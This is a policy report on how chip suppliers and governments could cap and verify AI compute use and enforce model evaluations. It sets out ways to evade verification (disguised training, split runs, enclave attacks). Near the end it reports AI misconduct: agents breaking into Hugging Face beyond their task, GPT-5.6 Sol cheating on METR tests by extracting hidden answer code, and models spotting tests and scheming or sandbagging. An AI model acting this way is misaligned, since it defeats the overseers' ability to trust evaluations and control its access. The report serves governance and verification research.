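The November rule sets a threshold of 12 million TPP for rentals to Chinese and other restricted companies. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which was never enforced, would have let each customer import more than twice that amount, 26.9 million TPP, every year without a licence.

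The threshold can be converted into training compute as follows:

1. An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so 12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 gives about 758 chips.
2. TPP is operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by bit length. In 16-bit arithmetic, 12 million TPP is therefore 750,000 trillion operations a second (12,000,000 ÷ 16), or 7.5 × 10¹⁷.
3. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data. At 40 per cent of their peak speed, they perform 3 × 10¹⁷ operations a second.
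4. A year has about 31.5 million seconds, which makes the total about 9.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train GPT-4 and that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ to train Grok 4. A developer with 758 H100s would need about two years to match the first figure and more than 50 to match the second. Both figures are outside estimates for older models, released in March 2023 and July 2025. Training could also take less time than this, because developers already do part of it with 8-bit numbers, which the chips can process up to twice as fast.

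The quota of 75,000 H200s is about 100 times as large as the rental threshold. At the same utilisation, those chips would perform about 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP in a year, nearly twice the estimate for training Grok 4. The US government was willing to let Alibaba own enough chips to train a model of that size in China, but required a licence for a data centre in Malaysia to rent it one per cent as many. The rental threshold also covers Blackwell chips, which Chinese companies can't legally buy, and this partly explains the difference. But the difference still shows that the United States has not settled on an amount of computing power that it considers dangerous.

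It is also unclear whose chips count towards the threshold. WilmerHale describe the threshold as applying to the combined access of all restricted companies at a data centre, while Katten refer to computing power provided to "a" restricted company. If a data centre rents 500 H100s to each of two unrelated Chinese companies, it exceeds the threshold on the first reading but not on the second. A contract that used a cap like this for a safety commitment should specify which reading applies.

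### Buyers with several sources

A supplier's sales records are a good measure of a buyer's holdings only if the buyer has no other supplier. If a company with a limit of 75,000 chips orders 60,000 from Nvidia and 60,000 from AMD, each manufacturer sees an order within the limit. A government that licenses both sales can add them up, and under the proposal Bloomberg described, AMD's MI325 chips would have counted towards the same 75,000. Licensed companies can also buy through intermediaries, so the government has to add up sales by final buyer. A buyer that uses front companies may still be able to exceed its limit.

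American records don't include Huawei's chips or smuggled ones. Hindustan Times' *China’s AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips* reports that DeepSeek has been training its next flagship model, V5, on Huawei's chips. Jay Goldberg, an analyst at Seaport Research, doubted that the January caps would be easy to enforce because Chinese companies had already found other ways to get the chips. The government can still enforce the cap on licensed sales, but that cap doesn't limit the total number of chips Chinese companies hold. To limit the total, buyers would have to declare all their chips and let inspectors check.

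Chips bought before a cap took effect cause a similar problem. The January rule counts exports of each product since its launch, but a Chinese company's older Nvidia chips of other models don't reduce its allowance. A supplier could instead limit the buyer's total holdings, including older chips. A buyer with 50,000 older chips and a limit of 75,000 could then receive only 25,000 more of equal power. A buyer already over the limit could receive none, but the supplier would have no simple way to make it give any up.

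A rental cap handles old chips better because it covers the service they provide, regardless of when the data centre bought them. An operator over the threshold can comply by ending a contract, without giving up any hardware.

### Renting from many small providers

The Bureau adds up the computing power at a single data centre or across "linked" ones, which are connected physically or digitally and share resources and workloads "as a unified whole". A Chinese developer that rented 700 H100s from each of ten unlinked providers would have 7,000 chips, more than nine times the threshold, but no single provider would exceed it.

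The 2023 rule makes this harder. According to WilmerHale, the Bureau says the rule already covers a Chinese company that uses more than half of a data centre's computing power. A provider with only 700 H100s therefore could not rent them all to the developer. Each of the ten providers would need at least 1,400, with other customers using the rest.

The developer would also struggle to use the chips for a single training run. Chips that train a model together have to exchange results constantly, and connections between distant data centres are much slower than those inside one. Developers have found ways to exchange results less often, but a run spread over ten sites would still be less efficient. Such a run might also make the sites "linked", although neither WilmerHale nor Katten says whether a customer's own software could create such a link. The providers might not know about each other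 anyway. The developer would hardly need to connect the sites to run a finished model or many small experiments.

This loophole is too small to replace the computing power Chinese companies rent now. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that China gets about a fifth of its computing power through remote access. Counting only systems suitable for training the most advanced models, it puts the share at a third, equivalent to roughly 1.2 million H100s. Replacing that with rentals just below the threshold would take nearly 1,600 unlinked providers.

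Renting inside the United States would be easier, since the November rule does not cover chips there. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) had warned that a rule limited to foreign data centres would encourage Chinese companies to rent in the United States. Industry insiders told the Hindustan Times that Chinese companies were already looking at data centres in the United States and Europe, using local companies with no obvious ties to China. They added that such arrangements were risky and that large enough groups of chips would be hard to find. ChinaTalk expects the government to clarify how the rule applies to American data centres. A supplier that wants to cap a developer's total would have to require every cloud provider, at home and abroad, to report large rentals to one place.

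### Algorithms that need less computing power

Even a cap without loopholes loosens over time, because developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with fewer operations. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a likely range of five to 14 months. The estimate is based on more than 200 test results from models of that period.

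The table applies those rates to a fixed cap of 758 H100s. It shows how many H100s a developer would need with today's methods to match what 758 could achieve later.

| Time after setting the cap | Halving every 14 months | Halving every 8 months | Halving every 5 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1,400 | 2,100 | 4,000 |
| 2 years | 2,500 | 6,100 | 21,000 |
| 3 years | 4,500 | 17,000 | 111,000 |

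On the middle estimate, the cap is eight times looser after two years. If that trend continued from Grok 4's release, a developer could match Grok 4 with a year's use of 758 H100s by about spring 2029. At the fastest rate, it could do so by late 2027, and at the slowest, not until 2032. The trend is a rough guide, because it measures how well models predict text rather than how well they reason or write software.

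DeepSeek's published figures imply that its V3 model, released in December 2024, used about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for its main training run. That is a sixth of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, yet V3 did better on common tests. OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, so the computing power needed for that level of performance had halved about every 11 months. This rate comes from only one pair of models, but it falls within the range. The FLOP figure also implies that 758 H100s could have trained V3 in about four months.

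A developer under a tight cap may benefit less from algorithmic progress than the overall trend suggests. Gundlach, Fogelson, Lynch and colleagues argue in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) that many of the gains depend on scale, and that progress for small models has been much slower. If so, a cap that keeps training runs small also keeps developers from using some of the better methods.

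To keep pace with the middle estimate, a supplier would have to lower the cap by about 65 per cent a year. After three years, the cap would have fallen from 758 H100s to 34, or about four servers. It would then apply to hospitals, universities and many ordinary businesses, and the supplier would have to check thousands of customers instead of a few dozen.

Lowering a cap is also much easier for rented chips than for sold ones. A cloud provider can offer fewer chips when the contract is renewed. A manufacturer that has sold a buyer 75,000 chips can't take back 49,000 of them a year later, unless the chips need licences to run. An agreement that depends on falling caps should therefore favour rentals, or start with a much lower limit on sales.

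A relative cap, such as half of American sales, avoids part of the problem because better algorithms help both countries, so the ratio still means roughly the same thing. That suits a government that mainly wants to stay ahead, but it won't keep everyone from building a model with some dangerous ability, because both sides will eventually have enough computing power to do so.

### How far a supplier can enforce the caps

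Performance ceilings and delivery caps are among the easiest conditions to enforce, because a supplier such as Nvidia can refuse to ship any chip that would exceed the limit. It doesn't have to catch the buyer afterwards or threaten it with a loss large enough to deter it. The main risks are that the supplier ignores its own limit to make a sale, or that the buyer gets chips elsewhere. A licensing government can reduce the first risk by checking customs records, but it needs location checks and inspections to reduce the second.

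Rental caps are less secure because they depend on audits of the data centre's customers. Mondaq reported in January that the Bureau's 2026 budget was due to include at least $10 million for enforcing restrictions on who uses advanced chips and for what. That is a small sum for checking data centres worldwide.

A buyer can also respect a cap on holdings and still do something dangerous. It could download or steal a powerful model that someone else trained and remove its safeguards, which takes far less computing power than training the model. Some specialised models also take relatively little computing power to train. EvolutionaryScale, an American company, used about 10²⁴ FLOP to train ESM3, a 2024 model that designs proteins. 758 H100s could do that in about six weeks. A model that helps design toxins might need no more than that. The cap also would not show whether a developer with 75,000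 chips had tested its models before releasing them.

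## Caps on the size of a training run

The reported quota for each approved Chinese company is 75,000 H200s. Suppose a company buys that many and promises not to train any model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. At 40 per cent of their peak speed, the chips could complete a run of that size in about 39 days. Delivery records would not show whether the company had done this, because it could also use the same chips to train smaller models or serve users.

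A supplier can enforce a cap on how many chips a buyer holds by refusing the next shipment, but a cap on training runs governs what the buyer does with chips it already has. The buyer also has to prove that nothing its chips did all year was part of one very large run. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) describes a weaker US rule, an executive order in effect from October 2023 to January 2025 that required developers to report runs above 10²⁶ FLOP. The government depended on developers to report themselves.

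According to Scher and Thiergart, a buyer can prove that its chips were not used in a large training run either by showing that they could not have taken part or by showing what they were used for instead. Either way, a verifier, such as a government, an international body or a firm of auditors, has to check the evidence. The table gives the main methods, with Scher and Thiergart's November 2024 estimates of how long each would take to develop.

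| Method | What the verifier needs | Time to develop |
|---|---|---|
| Accounting for all chip-hours | A register of every job, and some way to check it | Under a year |
| Re-running a sample of jobs | The developer's code, data and saved models, in a data centre both sides trust | One to five years |
| Classifying work from outside measurements | Sensors, and a brief look at the code to calibrate them | Under two years |
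| Limiting bandwidth between groups of chips | Inspections and cameras, but no code | Under two years |
| Secure processors attached to the chips | Sealed hardware on every chip or server | One to three years as an addition to existing chips; two to five built into new ones |

### Accounting for every chip-hour

In compute accounting, the operator of a data centre keeps a register of every job its chips run. The verifier measures how many hours the chips were active, confirms the declared jobs and subtracts their hours. If the remaining hours are too few for a forbidden run, the buyer has kept its promise.

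For example, a buyer runs 10,000 H100s for 90 days at 40 per cent utilisation (the ratio of actual to peak speed) and can't account for 5 per cent of the chip-hours.

1. The chips perform 10,000 × 989 × 10¹² × 0.4, or about 4 × 10¹⁸ operations a second.
2. Ninety days have about 7.8 million seconds, so the total is about 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP.
3. Five per cent of that is about 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

The unexplained hours would cover less than half of DeepSeek V3's main training run, so a verifier enforcing a cap of 10²⁶ operations could ignore them. But leaving the same 5 per cent of hours unexplained matters much more in a larger fleet.

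| H100s | Total FLOP in 90 days | 5 per cent of the total | Unexplained share that could hide a run of 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3.1 × 10²⁵ | 1.5 × 10²⁴ | None: the whole fleet is too small |
| 100,000 | 3.1 × 10²⁶ | 1.5 × 10²⁵ | 33 per cent |
| 1,000,000 | 3.1 × 10²⁷ | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | 3.3 per cent |

With a million chips, the verifier would have to account for about 97 per cent of chip-hours. If the buyer could spread a hidden run over a whole year, that share would rise to more than 99 per cent. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) expect methods with large margins of error to be most useful in the early years of an agreement, because fleets will grow and better algorithms will reduce the computing power that a dangerous model needs.

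Electricity meters on the servers can show how many hours the chips were active. It is much harder to work out how many operations the chips performed in those hours, because utilisation can range from below 1 per cent to about 90 per cent.

The verifier could assume that every declared job ran efficiently. Suppose the buyer declares a run of 10²⁵ FLOP and the verifier assumes 40 per cent utilisation. An H100 would then perform about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour, so the run would account for 7 million chip-hours. If the buyer's engineers reached 50 per cent, the run needed only 5.6 million, which leaves 1.4 million for secret work. If they reached only 30 per cent, it needed 9.4 million, and the verifier's estimate would leave 2.3 million unexplained even though the buyer was honest. Baker and colleagues suggest assuming the best utilisation that developers achieve, and helping honest operators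 to reach it.

Another approach is to estimate the number of operations from the electricity the chips use. But chips often repeat operations during training, because recalculating a result can take less memory than storing it. In an example from Scher and Thiergart, a developer declares a run of 10²⁵ FLOP for which the chips performed 1.5 × 10²⁵. A developer could disguise secret work as this kind of repetition. The agreement could limit repetition, but banning it entirely would make training considerably less efficient.

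### Re-running a sample of the declared work

The verifier also has to check that the jobs in the register took place. For training, the developer would save the model's weights at regular intervals and keep the data, settings and random seeds it used between saves. The verifier would pick a few intervals at random, repeat the training from the weights saved at the start of each, and compare the result with the next saved weights. A match is good evidence that the developer did the work, but Baker and colleagues warn that a developer might fake records that pass this test, so the verifier would need further tests to catch fakes.

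As with chip inspections, a fairly small sample is enough to detect false records. If one record in a thousand is false, 3,200 random checks have a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one false record (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*). But sampling the register can't find a job that the buyer never entered.

Cankaya and colleagues have designed a device to close this gap. It sits on every cable connecting the data centre to the outside world and calculates a hash, a short fingerprint, of all the data that passes. The verifier receives only the fingerprints, but can later choose some and require the buyer to produce the original data in a trusted facility, along with the declared job that generated it. If the buyer altered the data, the fingerprint would no longer match.

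With the device in place, the buyer could still train a model secretly inside the building but would struggle to get it out, because no declared job could have produced that data. Guards would still have to stop anyone from carrying the model out on a disk or sending it over a hidden radio link. The device exists only as a design. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration version to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

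Repeating a calculation exactly is hard because computers round numbers as they go, so two chips that add the same numbers in a different order can produce slightly different results. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, reproduced inference down to the last bit and used software to imitate one model of Nvidia GPU on another. This works only if the operator has recorded enough about how it ran the job.

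*Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) reports that when a verifier repeated part of a training run, the results differed slightly from the original. The differences were within an acceptable tolerance but grew when the verifier repeated a longer stretch. Repeating shorter stretches keeps the differences small, but the developer must record its progress more often, which slows training.

The trusted data centre is the biggest difficulty, because the developer has to bring its code, data and weights there. Scher and Thiergart point out that in a tense international situation, a government might guard these as closely as the location of its nuclear weapons. Baker and colleagues propose dividing control of the building. The verifier would supply and operate the computers, so the developer couldn't tamper with the tests. The developer would control the surrounding rooms, search people as they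 left, and limit how much information came out, so that in principle the verifier would learn only whether the records matched.

### Measuring power from outside

A verifier can measure how much power chips use without seeing the code they run. In a large training run, thousands of chips calculate at high power, then use less power while they exchange results, and repeat this cycle about once a second. Chips that answer users' requests use power less regularly, because the requests keep changing.

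Researchers tested three versions of this idea in 2026, measuring power at the chip, at its power cable and at the whole data centre. Rahman and Tajdari used readings that Nvidia's chips already produce, including power, temperature and memory use, collected once a second during 1,404 runs on nine models of GPU. Their software distinguished training from other work with 98.2 per cent accuracy. They then tried 20 families of techniques for disguising the work. On the hardest cases, accuracy fell to between 43 and 87 per cent.

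These readings pass through software on the server. A cloud customer doesn't control that software, so a cloud company could use the readings to monitor its customers. But the owner of a data centre could send the verifier false readings unless the chip protected them.

An outside sensor avoids this problem. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of an H200. From five-second recordings, their software distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy, even for AI models that were not in its training data. They also tested four ways of disguising training, each of which slowed it by between 28 and 69 per cent. When the software was trained on three disguises and tested on the fourth, it caught at least 99 per cent of cases for all but one disguise. For that one, it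 caught between 48 and 88 per cent, or at least 98 per cent after they added a rule for recognising one step of training. But the test used only one chip, and the verifier would need physical access to every chip it monitored and probably a permanent presence on site.

A meter on the main supply would be far easier to install. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated one that takes at least two readings a second. It detected at least 96 per cent of undisguised training in five-minute recordings, with false alarms in 1 per cent of recordings without a large run. They also simulated eight disguises. The most effective hid training in up to 73 per cent of recordings, but over a full day the meter detected 87 per cent of the runs that used this disguise. Some of the remaining 13 per cent would have escaped detection however long the verifier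 watched.

Even when the disguise worked, it required 93 per cent more computing power to reach the same result in a small training experiment. If that held for large models, a buyer that hid a training run of 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would get a model only as good as one from an undisguised run of about 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

All the power data in that study was simulated, and the researchers had not tested their own model of inference against real measurements. Other work with a regular cycle, such as processing a large batch of documents, could also set off an alarm. The simulated false-alarm rate was about one in a thousand over a whole day, so a verifier with a few thousand meters would have several honest operators to investigate each day.

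A buyer whose training runs are capped at 10²⁶ FLOP may still train any number of models below the cap, and each could set off the detector. A power meter can show that training took place on Monday and again on Thursday, but not whether both sessions trained the same model. Classification is therefore better suited to checking a stricter promise, that a particular data centre will only serve users. If the buyer is allowed to train models, the verifier also needs the register.

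Scher and Thiergart suggest calibrating the sensors at each site. Inspectors would read the code for an approved job while recording its power use, then leave. Later hours whose power use matched the recording would count as approved, and the verifier would ask about the rest. The inspectors would have to see the code again whenever the operator changed it substantially.

### Limiting the bandwidth between groups of chips

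The verifier could also make a large training run impractical without finding out what the chips are doing. When thousands of chips train a model together, each group has to share its updates to the model's weights with the others. Serving users takes far less data, because the groups only need to receive and send text.

Scher and Thiergart's example uses "pods" of 128 chips, with fast connections inside each pod and a very slow one to everything outside it. They base their figures on Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model with 405 billion weights.

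1. At two bytes per weight, a full set of corrections is about 810 gigabytes. Each step of training took about 6.2 seconds, so a pod would have to send and receive about 131 gigabytes a second.
2. A pod that serves users can read about 40,000 tokens, or fragments of words, a second. At 17 bits per token, it needs only 85 kilobytes a second.
3. Training therefore needs about 1.5 million times as much bandwidth.

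Developers can train with less communication than this. Scher and Thiergart allow for methods that compress the corrections a hundredfold and exchange them a hundred times less often, which would reduce the requirement to about 13 megabytes a second. They propose a limit of one megabit, or 125 kilobytes, a second, which is enough for text but only about a hundredth of what training with these methods would need. Their numbers are illustrative, and a real agreement would have to adjust them as methods changed.

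A single pod could still train a model. But 128 H100s at 40 per cent utilisation would perform only about 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP in a year, so reaching 10²⁶ FLOP would take more than 60 years.

The limit would inconvenience honest users. At one megabit a second, loading the Llama model into a pod would take about 75 days, so operators would need to switch to a fast connection periodically, perhaps every 48 hours. The verifier would have to make sure they didn't use those periods to share corrections. Pictures and video might also need more bandwidth than the limit allows.

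The operator would install special network equipment, and inspectors would check it with cameras and random visits. The pods might also need metal enclosures to block hidden radio links. But inspectors wouldn't need to see any code, which makes this method one of the easier ones for a government to accept. The method is also easy to reverse, because a state that left the agreement could put its old cables back.

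A chip supplier could make the limit harder to remove. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* describes chips that come in fixed pods and can exchange little data with anything outside the pod. It also describes a more flexible version with an adjustable cap on the number of connected chips or their total bandwidth, which would let a developer with permission for a large run connect more chips without buying new ones.

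### Secure processors attached to each chip

The tamper-proof enclosure that could protect a chip's location key could also hold a processor that monitors the chip's work. The processor might count the chip's operations, take occasional snapshots of its memory, or control which other chips it can communicate with. In a design from *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), these processors issue a signed receipt for each job. A developer could add up its receipts to show that they account for the full capacity of its data centres and that no job was part of a run above the cap. The verifier would not have to see the model or the data.

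If the enclosures really were tamper-proof, the verifier wouldn't need to know where the chips were. The supplier could also combine the processors with chip licences. Scher and Thiergart describe a regulator that renews a chip's licence only if the snapshots match the register, so a cheating buyer's chips would soon stop running. The other methods only detect or slow a breach, and someone else would have to punish it.

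Both sides would have to trust the processor. An American designer could leave a hidden way to read Chinese data, and a Chinese factory could add a hidden way to switch off the monitoring. According to a survey cited by Cankaya and colleagues, no method of detecting such tampering is sufficient by itself against a highly capable opponent. Nobody can patch a flaw in the silicon after manufacture. Cankaya and colleagues' own device therefore uses simple optical splitters, which let each side observe what the other side's equipment sends.

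Cost is another obstacle. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Adding a processor and an enclosure to existing servers would cost less, but would still require making and installing a very large number of both.

### Training spread over many sites

Developers have been learning to train a model in several places at once. In research from 2023 and 2024, groups of chips trained separate copies of a model for hundreds of steps before combining them. Scher and Thiergart report that this worked well for a model with 150 million weights, with the groups exchanging data 500 times less often than usual. The results were somewhat worse for a model with 1.1 billion weights. Both models were tiny compared with any model whose training would approach 10²⁶ FLOP, but later methods may work better.

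Exempting small data centres is risky because seven sites with 5,000 H100s each, running at 40 per cent utilisation, could together perform more than 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days. Scher and Thiergart doubt that an agreement could safely ignore even sites with hundreds or low thousands of chips, so the verifier might have to monitor many more sites.

However, a secret run of 10²⁶ FLOP leaves at least 10²⁶ FLOP of work unexplained, even if the buyer spreads it over fifty sites. The verifier can catch the run by adding up the unexplained work at all of the buyer's sites, if it knows about them all. This is harder when the buyer rents from several cloud companies. Rahman and Tajdari point out that the companies can detect a divided run only if each can recognise training on its own chips.

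### Reinforcement learning and inference

A cap on training runs made most sense when developers spent nearly all their computing power on one long run over a large collection of text. They now rely much more on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems, software scores the answers, and the developer adjusts the weights to make good answers more likely. Producing the attempts is inference, so if a developer spends 10²⁶ FLOP on reinforcement learning and four-fifths of it goes to attempts, someone reading a power meter would recognize only 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP as training.

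Bandwidth limits would help little because the attempts are text. Hundreds of isolated pods could produce them continuously and send them over the slow connection to a smaller group of chips that updated the model. Scher and Thiergart acknowledge that their limits might not slow this kind of training much, and that future agreements may also have to cover inference and later stages of training.

The agreement could count the attempts towards the cap. The register would then have to record where the output of each inference job went, and the verifier would have to check whether text that supposedly went to customers had ended up in a training set. Re-running a training job could reveal this, since the developer has to hand over the training data, but power meters could not. A developer might also improve an existing model's answers without further training, by letting it run for longer on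 each question, and a cap on training would not apply.

### A determined state

Most disguises slow training down, which could deter a company that is racing its competitors, but a government might accept the delay. If it ran training at half the normal speed so that its chips appeared to be serving users, it would need twice as much time or twice as many chips. Scher and Thiergart think some states could manage that. A state may also control the data centre, its staff and even the company that made the chips.

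The best response is to use several methods with different weaknesses. A false entry in the register might match the power readings but be caught when the verifier re-ran the job. If three independent checks each missed half of all violations, only one in eight would escape all three. In practice the checks wouldn't be fully independent, because the same government would be trying to defeat all of them.

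It would also have to keep its staff from reporting the violation. Large AI projects tend to employ hundreds of people, and Baker and colleagues recommend private interviews and rewards for whistleblowers. These measures need little new technology and could start well before secure processors are ready. How well they would work depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal those people are.

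### The supplier's part

A chip company can do some of this before it sells a chip. Nvidia could prevent owners from changing its chips' readings, leave room for a secure processor, or limit the connections between pods. It could then refuse to sell to anyone who rejected these features, and a government could require every exporter to include them.

The supplier can also replace the promise about training with promises that are easier to check. For example, the buyer could agree to keep a power meter running, maintain a register, and produce the records for any job within a week of a request. As with a refused inspection, a stopped meter or a missing record would itself be a breach. Baker and colleagues mention a precedent in nuclear non-proliferation, where inspectors can presume that a party refusing to cooperate has something to hide.

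Somebody has to interpret the results. If a buyer can't explain 4 per cent of its chip-hours, the cause could be a secret run, a faulty meter or inefficient engineers. To find out, experts would have to examine the code and re-run some of the work. Nvidia would be a poor choice because it profits from selling more chips, and an AI developer would be reluctant to show its methods to a company that also supplies its competitors. China would probably not accept an American agency as the only judge.

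The experts would also have to work quickly. The buyer with 75,000 H200s needs only 39 days to break its promise. In Kimpson and colleagues' simulation, the power meter detected 44 per cent of the most effectively disguised runs within an hour and 75 per cent within six hours. If the chips also needed a new licence every week, the supplier could stop such a run before it finished. A register that the verifier checked every three months would reveal the run too late.

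## Model evaluations and safety practices

A cap on training runs uses the size of a run as a rough guide to how dangerous the model might be. An evaluation examines the model itself. For example, testers might ask it to break into a practice computer network or explain how to make a toxin, and see how far it gets. A developer that wants chips could make four kinds of promise about evaluations and safety:

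- To have each new model evaluated before using or releasing it.
- To reach a certain result, such as a model that can't complete any of the attacks on the practice network.
- To act on a bad result by delaying the model, restricting who can use it, or stopping its training.
- To maintain safety practices, such as protecting the weights from theft and reporting serious incidents.

A developer can keep one of these promises and break another. For example, it could test a model thoroughly, learn that the model helps people make toxins, and release it anyway.

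A chip supplier sees very little of a buyer's model evaluations and safety practices. An evaluation uses a small amount of inference, which the supplier can't tell apart from the buyer's other work.

| The developer's promise | What a chip supplier can observe | Who could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Have the model evaluated | Nothing, unless the contract requires a report | The evaluator |
| Reach a certain result | A figure in a report | An evaluator with access to the model |
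| Act on a bad result | A public release, but not use inside the company | Someone inside the company |
| Protect the weights | At most, whether the chips' own protections are on | A security auditor |
| Report incidents | Incidents that victims or journalists make public | Staff, victims and investigators |

A chip supplier would know the same day if a developer sold a model it had promised to hold back. But models can do harm before release. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents went beyond their assigned task and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. California has since sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general alleges that this was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. If he is right, a supplier that relied on the news would have missed most of them.

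Developers can also refuse evaluations. In September 2026, Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a British AI safety institute, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026). A supply condition could restrict chip access for developers that refuse evaluations, as it could for those that refuse inspections.

### Testing the right model without leaking secrets

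Scher and Thiergart set three requirements for evaluating another country's model. The evaluator must test the same model the developer uses, neither side may learn the other's secrets, and the test must measure what matters.

Testing the right model is hard because developers often change a model between the outside tests and its release. A dishonest developer could also submit a weaker model. Both sides also need secrecy, which Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) call "mutual privacy" in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*. The developer doesn't want anyone to copy its weights, and the evaluator doesn't want the developer to see the test questions and train the model on the answers.

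A trusted execution environment, or enclave, can help with both problems. It is a protected part of a processor that encrypts its memory, so that even the computer's owner can't read it. It also provides attestation, a signed statement of which software it is running. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed an evaluation that works as follows:

1. The enclave starts up with software that both sides have approved, creates an encryption key, and signs a statement covering both. Each side checks the signature.
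2. The developer encrypts its model, and the evaluator encrypts the test, so that only the enclave can open them.
3. The enclave runs the test and produces one overall result.
4. It signs a statement that links the result to a hash of the model and another of the test. Anyone can look up the statement in a public log.
5. When the developer later offers the model to users, a second enclave calculates the model's hash and refuses to run it unless it matches the one in the log.

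The last step stops the developer from switching models after the evaluation. Schnabl and colleagues tried the system on a small Llama model with 8 billion weights, using Amazon's enclaves, which had no GPUs. Processing 100,000 tokens cost $5.80, about 48 times as much as on an ordinary GPU. They expect GPUs with built-in protection to reduce the multiple to about five. They also had to compress the model to fit it into the enclave, which probably helps explain why it scored 51 per cent on a general-knowledge test instead of 59 per cent. An evaluator would have to decide whether a compressed model was a fair substitute for the original.

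Larger models need many GPUs, but in 2024 Scher and Thiergart found that confidential computing on the H100 worked on only one GPU at a time. Nvidia's newer chips have removed that limit. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) reports that confidential computing on Blackwell systems also encrypts the connections between GPUs.

The security of enclaves is more doubtful. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) explains that Nvidia did not design its protection to withstand sophisticated physical attacks, such as opening the chip's package to probe the connections inside. That may be reasonable for a customer who rents chips from Amazon and worries about hackers, but it is a serious gap when someone who might cheat owns the chips and can take them to a laboratory.

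Attackers may not need a laboratory. In an attack called TEE.fail, researchers soldered a device costing less than $1,000 to a server's memory module and used it to extract secret keys from Intel and AMD processors. SecurityWeek reports that the attack also undermines Nvidia's protection, because attackers can use stolen keys to run AI work outside any enclave while appearing to run it inside one. A developer could use the same method to pass off a harmless model as its real one. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes an attack that uses only software to extract the secret from which one generation of AMD processors derives its signing keys.

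The two sides could run the evaluation in a data centre they both trust, like the one a verifier might use to re-run training jobs. That would protect the evaluation, but the developer would still serve its users from its own buildings, where a forged signature could hide a switch to another model. If the public can use the model, the evaluator can check for a switch more simply, by repeating some of the questions as an ordinary user and seeing whether the answers are similar. For a model that the developer uses only internally, Scher and Thiergart suggest inspectors, who would need to see much of the developer's code.

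Enclaves could also help with one of the safety practices, securing model weights. Nvidia's protection keeps a model's weights encrypted while they are in use, and the chip can attest that the protection is on. A supplier could require these attestations every week, but they would not show whether there is an unencrypted copy of the weights on another computer.

### Whether the test measures what matters

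METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June (METR, 2026). It tried to measure the model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need to do the software tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. But the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same way. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The measured time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR scored the cheating.

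| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

If a supply contract barred models with a time horizon above 50 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would pass under METR's standard method but fail under either of the other two. METR considers none of the three estimates robust. It relied instead on other test scores and the general trend in AI to conclude that the model was not far ahead of its rivals and could not fully automate AI research. A contract can require this kind of expert judgement but can't replace it with a numerical limit.

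In this case, METR would not have seen the cheating if an enclave had released only an overall score. Evaluators need to read what the model did and, according to Scher and Thiergart, may also need to retrain it or study its internal workings. Each extra kind of access makes it harder to agree in advance on what the enclave may reveal.

Models can also recognise that they are being tested. METR observed "substantial situational awareness" in GPT-5.6 Sol, including reasoning about the evaluation environment. A model that recognises a test could behave better than it would in real use, or deliberately answer badly to hide an ability. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025), a joint project with the British evaluator Apollo Research, found signs of scheming (pretending to share the developer's aims while secretly pursuing others) in models from several developers during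 controlled tests.

METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had noticed and reported GPT-5.6 Sol's bad behaviour. If a future model behaved much better, METR would worry that it had merely learned to avoid detection, so a clean result could justify less confidence than it seems to. METR argues that tests of a finished model can't settle whether it is avoiding detection, and that evaluators need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

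A supply condition might make this problem worse. A developer that sells to businesses usually wants its model to look capable, but a developer that would lose its chips if its model looked too dangerous has a reason to make the model look weak. It could train the model to do badly on known tests or give the testers poor tools. Scher and Thiergart say it may be impossible to prove that a test has drawn out the full abilities of a sufficiently advanced model.

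### A certificate from an outside evaluator

The supplier doesn't have to judge any of this itself. It could require a certificate from an accredited evaluator, in four steps:

1. A government accredits evaluators and publishes a list of what they must check.
2. An evaluator examines the developer and, if satisfied, issues a certificate that lasts for, say, six months.
3. Before each shipment, the supplier checks that the certificate is still valid.
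4. If the certificate has lapsed, the supplier stops deliveries until the evaluator renews it.

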